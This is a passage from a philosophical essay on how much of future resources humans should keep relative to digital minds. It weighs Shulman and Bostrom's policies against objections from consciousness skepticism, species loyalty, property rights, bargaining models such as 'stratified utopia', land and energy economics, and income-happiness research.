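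Mogensen examines a precise version of this reply, due to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, which lets each person count her own welfare k times as heavily as a stranger's. He finds that excusing people from dying for a tiny reduction in extinction risk requires an absurdly large k, possibly above 10^20 on estimates of the far future that include space settlement and digital minds. With a k that high, nobody would have to save billions of lives if doing so carried even the risk of an ordinary drive to the supermarket.

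The same test applies to the human share. One person's equal part of 0.01% of the Sun's output could run 240 billion digital minds. If each of them would live as well as she does, she may keep it only if k is at least 240 billion, and then she could also refuse a 3% risk of death that would save all eight billion people. But she needs far less than that to live. People today use an average of roughly 2,500 watts each, enough for 125 minds at 20 watts, so a k of 125 would protect her current standard of living. If digital minds are more efficient than brains, k has to rise in proportion. The reply therefore defends human survival much better than it defends the whole 0.01%.

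Other philosophers limit each person's duty to a fair share, meaning what she would have to give if everyone did their part. This limit works quite well for global poverty, because modest gifts from all rich people would be enough. Mogensen argues that it fails for the far future, where the demands stay extreme even if everyone complies. It also fails under B, because if every human complied, each would give everything.

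A further problem is that less demanding moralities also burden those who go without help. Mogensen thinks this point loses most of its force for future people, because a different policy would have led to different people being born, and few of those who do exist could say that it would have been better for them. But if humans keep resources that would have kept existing digital minds running, those minds can ask why their sacrifice is acceptable when the human one is too much to ask. The reply that B demands too much of humans is therefore strongest before such minds exist, and for resources that humans already own. Even then, it shows only that humans may refuse to choose B, even though the total would still be higher under B.

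### A society that discards its founders

A society that lets its founders die out once they stop being useful may not protect anyone's welfare well. The rule that removes humans would also remove every digital mind once somebody found a more efficient replacement. Baum and Owe describe an AI that spreads from Earth, converts the nearest region, and then discovers a better method. They suggest that it could leave the first region as it is, use the new method further out, and do the same each time it found a better one. Each generation would keep a reserve, and little would be lost as long as most of space was unused.

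A total utilitarian can answer that a society which keeps replacing its members with happier ones looks after total welfare extremely well. Its members might approve, since designers could make minds that accept being replaced. Whether the guardian objection succeeds depends on why the society discarded humans. It may have acted on a sincere moral theory, or it may not care about those who can no longer defend themselves, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which. An uncaring society would probably treat its weaker digital members badly too.

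Nobody has evidence on how likely each case is, but even a very small effect would favour C. If loyalty to humans made the society more reliable, and so raised the expected value of everything it does by a little over 0.01%, C would beat B by the utilitarian's own standard. But loyalty to existing minds could also do harm. If it led a society to keep running poor early designs across billions of galaxies, the loss would be far greater than anything humans could use.

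## The case for leaving humans much more

Other critics of Policy C think 0.01% is far too little for humans. Some doubt that software can have welfare at all. Others accept that it can, but think it is permissible for humans to put other humans first, or to keep what they own even if it would do more good elsewhere. These objections are independent, and they support quite different shares.

### Doubts about digital welfare

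Bostrom and Shulman start from the substrate-independence thesis, which holds that any system running the right kind of computation can be conscious, whether it is made of living cells, like a brain, or silicon chips. They cite papers by the philosophers John Searle (1980) and Ned Block (1981) as examples of views they reject.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he gives answers so good that they believe he speaks Chinese, though he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors,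 and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

Block's 1981 paper describes a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the next one. It would talk as well as a person without any intelligence. Supporters of substrate independence can agree with this, because looking up an answer is not the right kind of computation. His recent work challenges substrate independence more directly. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block distinguished access consciousness, where information is available for reasoning, decisions and speech, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like. He thinks machines may have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post on his argument, explains that the brain's computations depend on lower-level biological processes, and that Block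 takes seriously the idea that consciousness requires those processes. If it does, a chip could copy everything a neuron computes and still lack something consciousness requires.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further and ties consciousness to life. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, introduces a prize-winning essay in which Seth argues against the idea that complex computation can produce consciousness. Block is more open to other materials, so on his view engineers might still build conscious machines. But those machines might need special hardware, and they might cost more to run and be harder to copy than software.

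For support, Bostrom and Shulman cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. Her behaviour would never change. If experience depended on living cells, it would have to fade or vanish while she kept insisting that everything looked as vivid as before. Chalmers found this very hard to believe. Someone who shares Block's view can reply that her words come from the computation, which the chips preserve, so she would say the same thing whether or not her experience had faded.

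Neither side has a decisive test. Block thinks there are objective facts about what experiences feel like but that nobody knows how to measure them. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel lists Searle, Block and Seth among prominent theorists who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. But 70% of the AI researchers in a 2024 survey he cites expected it by 2100.

If the doubters are right, C spends 99.99% of all resources on nothing. For the people who would otherwise have had those resources, the loss may be small. According to Shulman and Bostrom, C is already at least 90% as good for humans as having everything, so the mistake would cost them at most 10% of the best they could get. Someone who is unsure can compare A and C:

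- If digital minds have welfare, C scores 99.99% by the total utilitarian standard and A scores close to zero.
- If they have none, only humans count, and C scores 90% against 100% for A.

If we average the scores, C does better as long as the chance that digital minds have welfare is above about 9%. This threshold depends heavily on the 90% figure. If C were only half as good for humans as A, the chance would have to be above a third.

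A total utilitarian who doubts that digital minds can have welfare has more to lose from leaving humans only 0.01% of resources. If only living brains can have welfare, the other 99.99% could support about ten thousand times as many humans at the same standard of living, and giving it to digital minds would forgo nearly all the possible welfare. She might still favour digital minds as a gamble. If digital minds that had welfare would get a thousand times as much of it as humans from the same resources, favouring them gives a higher expected total unless the chance that they have welfare is below 0.1%. But someone who dislikes betting the whole future on an unsettled theory of consciousness could divide the resources evenly between a larger human population and digital minds, which would secure about half of the possible value whether or not digital minds have welfare.

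She could also wait. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, and humans could leave distant galaxies unassigned until they know more. Waiting would be much harder to justify for resources that existing digital minds need to keep running. It also might not settle anything if nobody ever finds a way to measure experience.

On some desire theories, a system can have welfare without feeling anything, so doubt about whether digital minds are conscious does not settle whether they have welfare. Shulman and Bostrom also note that some philosophers do not think consciousness is necessary for moral status. Still, most people who became convinced that digital minds felt nothing would probably see little reason to give them a galaxy.

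### Loyalty to the human species

In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2006) defends a preference for humans that doesn't depend on humans being better than anything else. He argues that things are important only from the points of view of particular creatures, and that humans matter a great deal from ours. There is no cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. People who rush to save strangers from a burning building because the strangers are human need only believe that humans matter more to them, not that humans matter more from a cosmic point of view.

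Critics call this preference for humans speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replied that racists, when challenged, usually tried to justify themselves with false claims about intelligence or character. People who say "it's a human being" don't usually offer any further reason, and they don't seem to need one. Critics who would replace humanity with a property such as rationality or self-awareness must also explain why that property matters. If it matters because people value it, then being human matters too, since people also value that. If it matters because the universe is simply better for containing it, the critic has returned to the cosmic point of view.

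The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that this difference from racism is an accident of history, since a racist could also treat race as a basic reason and refuse to say more. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked, and that Williams himself admitted the difference doesn't prove that preferring humans is innocent. Savulescu's point still seems important, because if people can treat membership of a group as a basic reason, they need some other way to tell acceptable loyalties from ugly ones.

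Williams ended with a story that fits digital minds better than his remarks about animals do. In it, benevolent and reasonable aliens arrive, and they are much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They propose to painlessly remove any human habits they find destabilising. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist in the name of humanity. Williams thought loyalty to one's species was a coherent reason to resist, and his last question to anyone who sided with the aliens on principle was which side they were on.

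The story also limits what humans can claim. Williams wrote that the only question about animals is how we should treat them, because they cannot argue back. Anyone who took the same view of intelligent aliens would have "seriously underestimated the problem", both ethically and probably in terms of self-interest. Digital minds that can argue, negotiate and keep agreements would be in the aliens' position. Loyalty to humans might justify refusing to die out for digital minds, but it would not justify letting humans alone decide how to divide resources.

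Loyalty to humans also doesn't settle how much more their welfare should count. Grau argues that being human counts morally, but he does not try to say how much, and he allows that an animal could sometimes have equal or higher status. The earlier calculation shows roughly how strong the preference would have to be. Suppose again that the economy is a million times larger than today's, the human population is the same size, and a unit of resources produces a thousand times as much welfare in digital minds as it would for an average person now. At η = 1, C is the best division only for someone who counts human welfare 100,000 times as heavily as digital welfare. A 10% share is best only for someone who counts it 100 million times as heavily. Hardly anyone would claim to value even their own child that much more than a stranger.

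Most people don't think about their families this way, however. A parent usually makes sure her own child is safe, fed and educated before she thinks about what the same money would do for others. A duty of this sort could guarantee every human a very good life without requiring an enormous weight, but it does little to settle who should get the rest.

Shulman and Bostrom observe that governments, too, are generally more generous to their own citizens than to foreigners who are poorer, would benefit more, and deserve help just as much. Rich countries usually give well under 1% of their national income in foreign aid. If humans treated digital minds as rich countries treat the foreign poor, they would keep over 99% of all resources, which is close to Policy A. But many philosophers think rich countries should give much more.

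### Is it discrimination?

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. People once widely accepted similar positions and used them to justify oppressing many human groups and abusing animals, so they think anyone who defends a human privilege should first examine that record. They allow that some unequal treatment may be justified, since some digital minds would differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's, and we may owe them very different things. But such differences don't justify giving less to a digital copy of a human brain, or to a mind whose needs are greater than ours.

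In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose two principles for judging moral status. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in the material that implements them. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came into existence, so a mind does not lose status because a company designed it.

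Bostrom and Shulman mention two views on which a being's moral status depends on more than its mental capacities. The philosopher Mary Ann Warren argued that relationships can raise a being's status, which would explain why human babies and pets count for more than their capacities alone would suggest. Shelly Kagan holds that a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the process that produced the human could easily have produced someone with ordinary abilities. Both views might favor humans, but Warren's could also favor AIs. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a simple AI might count for more if much more advanced AIs cared about it.

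The principles allow more partiality than they may seem to. Two beings with equal status can have different interests at stake. A doctor might give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient rather than an older one of equal status because the younger patient will benefit for longer. Parents can owe special duties to their own children while accepting that other children matter equally, and promises create further duties. The principles therefore allow someone to say that she owes more to humans, though not that a digital mind matters less because it runs on silicon.

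They also do nothing to persuade someone who doubts that computers can be conscious. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the substrate principle has a misleading name, because it compares only beings with the same conscious experience. Someone who believes that consciousness requires neurons can accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests.

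Defenders of human privilege face a harder problem in deciding which humans and digital minds are close enough to favour. Most people justify spending more on their compatriots by appeal to a shared community, but digital minds could belong to that community too. Shulman and Bostrom expect that they might work as administrators, advisors, factory workers and personal assistants, and that people may have closer ties to them than to humans on the other side of the world. If social ties justify favouritism, some digital minds would come before some humans. A defender who puts every human first because of species alone can no longer use the comparison with citizenship and has to rely on something like Williams's loyalty.

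### Not creating them at all

Some philosophers would avoid the conflict by never creating beings with stronger claims than ours. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) argues that there could probably be beings with a higher moral status than people, which he calls post-persons. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some, and people have more. Since reasoning can presumably keep improving without limit, he thinks there is probably a further level above ours.

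Agar then argues that people would lose even if post-persons treated them exactly as they deserve. Most of us accept killing a few people in a supreme emergency, such as sacrificing some workers to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town, but not killing people in experiments for the sake of great benefits. But we do use lower beings to benefit higher ones, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or test treatments for human diseases on monkeys. If people no longer had the highest status, Agar argues, post-persons might be entitled to use us in the same way. He compares post-persons to a need that we would create ourselves. Nobody has a duty to create post-persons, so we can avoid the need by not creating them.

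He also doubts that people would get compensation. We would give an expensive new treatment for Parkinson's disease to monkeys only after treating every human patient, even if the monkeys had suffered in the research. In the same way, post-persons might help people only once they had met all their own needs. Digital minds might never reach that point, because their number could keep growing.

Agar calls the creation of post-persons morally bad because of the penalties it would impose on people. Douglas (2012) agrees that post-persons are possible but rejects this conclusion for the reasons in his title, *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) objects that the argument is biased in favour of people. Agar's argument leaves open whether the good lives of post-persons could make up for the penalties.

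Agar's argument concerns moral status, whereas Shulman and Bostrom mostly discuss minds that benefit more from resources. His argument applies fairly easily to those minds too, since their claims would also outweigh ours. But it doesn't obviously support a larger human share. Agar allows that people might do well if progress created enough to satisfy everyone at once, and C is meant to guarantee that. His argument best supports securing the guarantee before creating the minds, and delaying their creation if nobody can enforce it.

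### Who owns the future?

Many deontologists hold that giving away one's own goods is optional and that taking other people's is wrong. If they are right, humans may keep their property even when digital minds would benefit more from it. Nozick defended a version of this view, on which a distribution is just if people acquired their holdings fairly and exchanged them voluntarily, whatever pattern results. If humans came to own nearly everything in this way before digital minds arrived, his theory gives no reason to redistribute it.

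*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* warns against assuming that deontology demands little. It mentions an argument that contractualism, which bases morality on principles people could reasonably agree to, requires as much giving as utilitarianism does. It suggests that this probably wouldn't extend to giving everything to super-beneficiaries, because they probably wouldn't face death or serious suffering without it. That may be wrong for some of them, because a mind that can't pay for its hardware faces death if owners delete old minds to make room for newer ones.

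Protecting existing property rights could leave humans with a very large or very small share. If the economy becomes a million times larger and humans keep only their present wealth, they will hold about a millionth of the total, a hundredth of what C gives them. If they also own everything their investments earn, they could hold most of it. The dispute is then over who owns the work of digital minds. A company pays to build a digital mind, but parents also pay to raise their children and don't own their children's wages. Bostrom and Shulman think an AI that can give informed consent should not have to work without it.

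The people who built the technology have a further claim. Bostrom and Shulman see no conflict between global fairness and sizable private returns for developers and investors. But this is a better argument for rewarding a few thousand humans than for giving humanity a large share. AI systems might have similar claims, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that well-behaved ones may deserve compensation for the great benefits they bring. The dead might also have a claim, since their discoveries made the technology possible. Bostrom and Shulman say past generations should possibly count as equal beneficiaries of humanity's share, perhaps by having their wishes carried out. Roughly 117 billion people have ever been born, so people alive now would get about 7% of that share if it were divided equally.

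The biggest difficulty for property rights is that almost nothing in space belongs to anybody yet. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Even if humans owned the whole planet, they would have far less than C offers, since 0.01% of the Sun's output is more than 200,000 times as much energy as reaches Earth. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that existing property arrangements do not offer a stable framework for the future. They want new agreements to supplement the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars countries from claiming territory in space, and to reduce the risk of conflict.

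Theories of property disagree about who could claim the rest. John Locke held that people come to own unclaimed things by mixing their labour with them, as long as they leave enough for others. Robert Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. A rule of first possession would probably favour digital minds, which could travel further and survive more easily. Equal division would favour whoever was alive at the time. Before digital minds exist, humans could divide everything in space among themselves, but a century later they might be a tiny minority of the claimants. Humans who want a large share therefore have a strong reason to settle the question early, but digital minds could then fairly complain that nobody had represented their interests.

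### How much should humans ask for?

Bostrom and Shulman describe the cases for their three minimum levels as "plausible but decreasingly strong". The table adds C for comparison and assumes 10 billion people, 20 billion reachable galaxies and 100 billion stars per galaxy.

| Human claim | Total human share | Compared with C | Stars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fantastically good life for everyone | no fixed share | depends on its cost | depends on its cost |
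| One quadrillionth of accessible resources each | 0.001% | a tenth | 2 million |
| Policy C | 0.01% | the same | 20 million |
| Control of a significant fraction, such as 10% | 10% | 1,000 times as much | 20 billion |

If each person got a quadrillionth (10^(−15)) of the total, ten billion people would together get 10^(−5), or 0.001%. The claimed 10% is a thousand times C, which is 0.01%.

The three claims also need different support. The claim that everyone should have a fantastically good life needs very little, since almost any moral view that gives humans some weight would approve of it if it took few resources. The claim to a fixed amount for each person goes further and resembles an equal claim on things that nobody owns yet. The total would rise with every birth unless the claim covered only people alive at the start, whereas a 10% share would stay the same however many humans there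 were. The 10% claim is for "incumbent humanity", so it relies on humans having been there first, or on some other reason to favour them.

If 0.01% of resources already provides 90% of what humans want, welfare alone gives weak support for leaving them 10%. The thousandfold increase would add at most ten percentage points for humans, while digital minds would lose about 10% of the welfare they could have had. Someone who wants the larger share has to reject the 90% figure or value something other than welfare.

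One possible reason to leave humans much more is to give them power. Bostrom and Shulman write that humans should "control" the 10%, distributed broadly among them, and people can control resources without consuming them. Humans could use part of their share to run digital minds, which would reduce the loss by utilitarian standards, and still keep enough influence to defend the agreement if digital minds later wanted to break it. It is unclear whether 10% would be enough to defend it, because digital minds that think thousands of times faster might overpower humans who owned far more.

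## What the share is a share of

Shulman and Bostrom state all three policies as shares of "resources" but never define the word. Their appeal to the enormous wealth that digital minds would create suggests they mean a share of everything owned in the future economy. In their 2023 restatement, they measure one minimum level for humans against the resources of the accessible universe and another against natural resources and wealth together. Depending on what the share is measured against, 0.01% could make every human rich or leave most without food.

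### All wealth, new wealth or particular resources

On the broadest reading, humans get 0.01% of all wealth, including what they own today. Let the growth factor, G, be the size of the future economy divided by the size of today's. If the human population stays the same, the average human ends up with 0.0001 × G times today's average.

On a second reading, humans keep what they have today and get 0.01% of whatever the economy adds. The average human then has 1 + 0.0001 × (G − 1) times today's average.

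| Growth factor (G) | Average human with 0.01% of all wealth | Average human with today's wealth plus 0.01% of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 of today's average | today's average |
| 100 | 0.01 of today's average | 1.01 times |
| 10,000 | today's average | 2 times |
| 1,000,000 | 100 times | 101 times |

Once the economy is a million times larger, the two readings give almost the same result. The difference matters before then, because a rule that gave humans 0.01% of everything from the first day would starve them long before the economy grew enough for that share to make them rich.

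The length of the dangerous period depends on how fast the economy grows. An economy grows 10,000-fold in a little over 13 doublings. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and he guesses that an economy run by copies of human brains might double every week to every month. At today's pace, humans would wait about 200 years to get back to where they started. At the pace Hanson guesses, they would wait between three months and a little over a year, which is still longer than people can survive without food.

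Some people could also lose even if the average person did not. If humans divided their 0.01% equally, someone who now has a thousand times the average would be worse off until the economy was 10 million times its current size. Only the second reading protects everyone's current position at every stage of growth.

Even the second reading protects people only if "what they have today" includes their income. Hanson puts wages at about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, and billions of people own little besides their ability to work. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that wages may hold up or even rise for a while. In the long run, it argues, land and energy will limit the economy because investment can't make more of them, and human wages will then probably fall below what a person needs to live. A worker could then keep everything she owns and still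 not earn enough to live on. To leave nobody worse off, the rule has to guarantee today's standard of living as well as today's property.

A third reading applies the percentage to particular resources, such as land on Earth. Leaving humans only 0.01% of Earth's surface would be disastrous for them. The surface is about 510 million square kilometres, so their share would be 51,000, roughly the size of Costa Rica. Ten billion people would get about 5 square metres each, including ocean. But the split could differ from one resource to another. For example, humans could keep all of Earth while digital minds take most of the energy and matter in space.

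### Sunlight, fields and heat

Energy is a useful test of these readings because both bodies and computers need it. Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, and 0.01% of that is 17 terawatts, slightly less than the roughly 20 terawatts people use now.

The share is worth much less than this suggests, because the 20 terawatts don't include the sunlight that grows food. Cropland covers about 3% of Earth's surface, 300 times as much as the human share would allow. At today's yields, 0.01% of the surface would feed roughly 27 million people. Humans could try to make food in factories with electricity instead. If solar panels turned a fifth of the share's sunlight into electricity, each of ten billion people would have about 340 watts. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the factories would have to turn nearly a third of the electricity into food, leaving the rest for heating,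 transport and everything else.

The same percentage of the Sun's whole output, divided among ten billion people, would give each person about 4 terawatts, or a fifth of what all of humanity uses today.

But she could not use it on Earth, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 extra watts per square metre, or around 2,000 terawatts over the planet. About 500 people using their full 4 terawatts on Earth would add as much heat. If all ten billion did so, each square metre of Earth would have to give off more heat than a square metre of the Sun's surface does.

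Solar panels on the ground largely avoid this problem, since the ground would have absorbed most of that light anyway. But only 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth, about 8,500 times what people use now, so even capturing all of it would not quite supply 10,000 times today's energy. Reaching G = 10,000 without leaving Earth would require each unit of energy to produce more value than it does now. That may well happen, since energy efficiency has improved for a long time and digital minds may use very little power. But the growth that would make C attractive, to a million times today's economy or more, is much more plausible if digital minds can use energy and matter in space.

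If the economy stays on Earth, humans need an exception for the land that feeds them. Keeping today's cropland would take 3% of Earth's sunlight, 300 times what digital minds give up under C. Once digital minds can use the whole Sun, the exception takes only a tiny fraction of the available light, because Earth catches so little of it.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), an essay from MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that needing only a small share of resources doesn't by itself protect anyone. If a superintelligence owned the Sun's output, the sunlight falling on Earth would be about the same fraction of its wealth as $77 was of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. Some people hope that humans could keep their sunlight by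 trading, because economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. MIRI replies that this result assumes both countries go on existing. It doesn't show that what humans make with Earth's sunlight is worth more to a superintelligence than the sunlight itself. For example, horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate.

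This argument is about machines that care nothing for humans, whereas C assumes that digital minds will keep an agreement, either because they want to or because something holds them to it. Those minds would give up little by sparing Earth, which matters because a promise is easier to keep when it requires almost no sacrifice. Humans would be sensible to ask for Earth first and a percentage of resources second.

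### Dividing near from far

Reserving Earth for humans is a small-scale example of dividing resources by distance. Such a division works when one side cares mostly about nearby places and the other does not, as in Forethought's deal, which gives the Milky Way to people with common-sense values and everything else to total utilitarians.

In that bargain, humans get much less than the share in C. They get one galaxy, the Milky Way, while 0.01% of the 20 billion galaxies that Moorhouse and MacAskill count would be two million. But one galaxy still provides about ten stars for each of ten billion people. If the human share is meant to give people good lives close to home, even 0.01% may be far more than they need. If some humans also want to fill distant galaxies, they will compete with digital minds for them.

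Forethought adds other differences between groups that could make a division easier. Some may want star systems with rocky, habitable planets, which a computer does not need. Some may want their benefits soon, while others are willing to wait billions of years. Groups may also differ in how they feel about risk. For example, it may be impossible to know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy until someone gets there, so a group that minds uncertainty less could take the galaxies that others would rather avoid.

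The most developed version of this idea is called "stratified utopia". It divides the cosmos into shells around Earth. Life on Earth stays much like today's, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. People in the next few shells live for centuries, or have bodies they can redesign. Further out there are virtual worlds, then minds that are not meaningfully human, and finally matter arranged to produce as much welfare as possible.

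Its proposer illustrates the bargain with two equations. Let x be the fraction of nearby resources that goes to "exotic" values, such as maximising total welfare, and y the fraction of distant resources that goes to them. "Mundane" values, such as raising children and seeing friends at the weekend, get the rest. The two sides score each division as follows:

Mundane: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

Exotic: x + 100y

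Each side cares a hundred times as much about one kind of resource as about the other. Suppose that without an agreement they would split everything equally, so x and y are both 0.5 and each side scores 50.5. If the side with mundane values gets everything nearby and the side with exotic values gets everything far away, so that x = 0 and y = 1, each scores 100, about 99% of the 101 it would score by taking everything. With the opposite division, x = 1 and y = 0, each side scores 1.

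Two standard theories of bargaining recommend full separation. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement, and here each side gains 49.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

The result depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose humans own everything, so x and y are both 0. The mundane side already scores 101, and giving up the distant galaxies would lower its score to 100. The exotic side would gain 100 points, but the mundane side has no selfish reason to agree. If digital minds owned everything and had purely exotic values, the positions would be reversed, and sparing Earth and its surroundings would lower their score by one point. In either case the owner would be making a small gift, whereas two equally powerful sides would both clearly gain from the same deal.

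The gift is easier to imagine if individual people hold both kinds of value, as the proposer says he does. Someone who wants to raise children on Earth and also wants the universe to contain as much welfare as possible can agree to the division without losing anything she cares about.

The proposer puts the chance of a stratified utopia at about 5%, which is the product of four rough estimates:

- 75% that resources go to whichever values care most about them
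- 50% that mundane and exotic values have similar influence when the division happens
- 45% that mundane values keep caring mainly about nearby resources
- 30% that the arrangement lasts

He calls the multiplication naive and says his view could easily change. The low total does not count strongly against C, because he is estimating how likely such a future is, while Shulman and Bostrom are arguing about which futures to aim for. But he puts the chance of it lasting at 30%, so agreeing on a division may be easier than keeping it.

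A reader objected that some ideals conflict however far apart the people who hold them live. One person may see wild nature as full of horrible suffering, while another would find it torture to live in an environment managed entirely by AI. Giving them separate galaxies does not help if both care about what happens on Earth. The proposer answered that people who want to end wild animal suffering usually care about scale, so the far larger distant resources should matter more to them. He admitted that he had no good answer for someone who could not bear any suffering on Earth, but he thought such people were rare and that contested holy places were a more common problem. On Jerusalem's Temple Mount, some people would grieve if the Jewish Temple were never rebuilt, and others would grieve if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it, no matter how many galaxies either group received.

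The reader also expected that the winner of a war over values would take everything. That is a better reason to agree early than to give up on agreement. Humans and digital minds have an advantage here, because digital minds need not be attached to particular places on Earth unless their designers make them so. Uploads are the likely exception, since a copy of a person who loved Jerusalem would presumably still love it.

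People could also divide resources by time, with humans using everything for the first million years and digital minds taking over afterwards. But then the humans living on Earth when that period ended would lose their home.

Dividing resources by distance could leave humans militarily weak. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to space could soon grow far larger than one without it, leaving the smaller society powerless in a conflict. Humans who kept only Earth would be in that position. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the first wave of settlement may claim almost every resource anyone will ever have, possibly within decades, and that these resources may go to whoever grabs them first. The terms of the division would therefore have to cover distant galaxies before anyone sets out for them. Digital minds would also need some nearby matter and energy at first to launch their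 ships, just when humans most want to protect what is close to them.

### What would land cost?

If humans receive their share as money or stock rather than territory, what it buys depends on prices. Hanson argues that the wealth of people who own land or machine businesses would grow about as fast as the economy, and that "any small part of this wealth" should let humans "live comfortably somewhere". Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* quotes him as expecting that the few remaining biological humans might keep a high standard of living while most of humanity's robot descendants live near subsistence.

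The word "somewhere" matters, because Hanson's article also describes the cities these minds might build. Some workers could have bodies a few millimetres tall, and many billions might fit into a space the size of a skyscraper. They would pay "astronomical rents that would exclude most humans". Most humans would then have to live elsewhere, and whether they could live there comfortably depends on how far the high rents spread.

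In a simple model, the economy is a million times larger than today's but still entirely on Earth, and ten billion humans receive 0.01% of all income. Measured in manufactured goods, the average human is about 80 times as rich as today. But if humans and digital minds spend the same fraction of their incomes on land, humans get 0.01% of it, or about 1.5 square metres each. Even if humans spent 90% of their income on land and digital minds spent only 10%, each human would get only about 13 square metres. Today's cropland, divided equally among ten billion people, would give each about 1,500 square metres. So average income could rise 80-fold in manufactured goods while almost nobody could afford a field of wheat.

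The model is a worst case, because factories might produce food without fields, and many digital minds might not want to live on Earth. Once they can use the Sun's full output, land on Earth is worth little to them as a source of energy, and humans with 0.01% of the Sun's energy could easily outbid them for the land.

Digital minds may want to be close to one another. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back. To a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human, this would feel like more than 40 minutes. Hanson expects fast growth to favour local production over slow transport, which would be another reason to stay close together. The best places for digital minds to live could therefore stay crowded and expensive even with billions of empty planets available. If the first crowded places are on Earth, humans will be bidding against digital minds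 for space from the start.

Humans who own land gain when its price rises, so rising prices mainly threaten renters and people whose other investments grow more slowly than land prices. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that ordinary savers can keep up, because funds that follow the stock market miss much of the economy, especially new companies, and the fastest-growing businesses may need little outside money. Suppose the economy doubles 20 times and a saver's investments double only 18 times. She is about 260,000 times richer, but if land prices rise as fast as the economy, she can afford only a quarter as much land as before.

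Owning machines may also pay less than owning land. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* compares two cases. In the first, machines are very valuable while scarce but soon run out of important uses, so their owners' share of income falls as they build more. In the second, machines can keep adding value however many there are, and income from owning them can outgrow wages without limit. Workers benefit in the first case if the population is fixed, because labour stays scarce. But if digital minds can copy themselves, labour would be plentiful too, and much of the income would probably go to whoever owned the land and energy.

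Large human holdings also carry a risk of conflict. In a 2016 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan noted that humans in Hanson's scenario would own most of the wealth while contributing nothing to the economy, and that uploads would vastly outnumber them. Uploads may live through years in a single day, so a small chance of conflict in each of their generations becomes a large one within a human lifetime. If uploads ran a thousand times faster than humans, about 2,700 of their 30-year generations would pass in 80 years, and a 0.1% chance of conflict in each would give a cumulative chance of about 93%. This is a reason to prefer C to a much larger human share, since there is less to gain from robbing people who own 0.01%.

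The simplest protection against high prices is to give humans land and energy directly, along with a percentage of future growth. Humans would have to be exempt from taxes based on the market value of land, or they might have to sell their homes to pay. The agreement would also need to say whether individual humans may sell their land. If sales are allowed, high prices will tempt many to sell, and their children could inherit a fortune but have nowhere on Earth to live. If sales are banned, humans will own some of the most valuable land in the economy without being able to spend any of its value.

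## How quickly human gains from resources flatten

Land, energy and a guaranteed income could keep humans comfortable, but Shulman and Bostrom's 90% figure can be right only if the benefit of extra resources shrinks very quickly as people get richer. Nobody has ever been as rich as the average human would be under Policy A, so the closest evidence comes from surveys of people's happiness and income.

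### Does happiness stop rising?

For about a decade, the best-known answer was that the gain from extra income stops at around $75,000 a year. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans from 2008 and 2009. Respondents rated their lives from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible. They also answered yes-or-no questions about whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry or sadness the day before. Life ratings kept rising with income as far as the data went, past $120,000, but daily feelings stopped improving at about $75,000.

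A plateau like this would make Policy C look excellent to a hedonist. Once 0.01% of the economy was enough to give every human $75,000 a year, more money would not make them any happier.

But a later study, *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021), found no plateau. Killingsworth used a phone app that signalled people at random moments and asked "How do you feel right now?" They answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". He collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, and average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of household income. The slope was 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it. Killingsworth suspected that the earlier study's yes-or-no questions had produced its plateau, because someone who has already said yes to being happy yesterday has no way to report being happier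 still.

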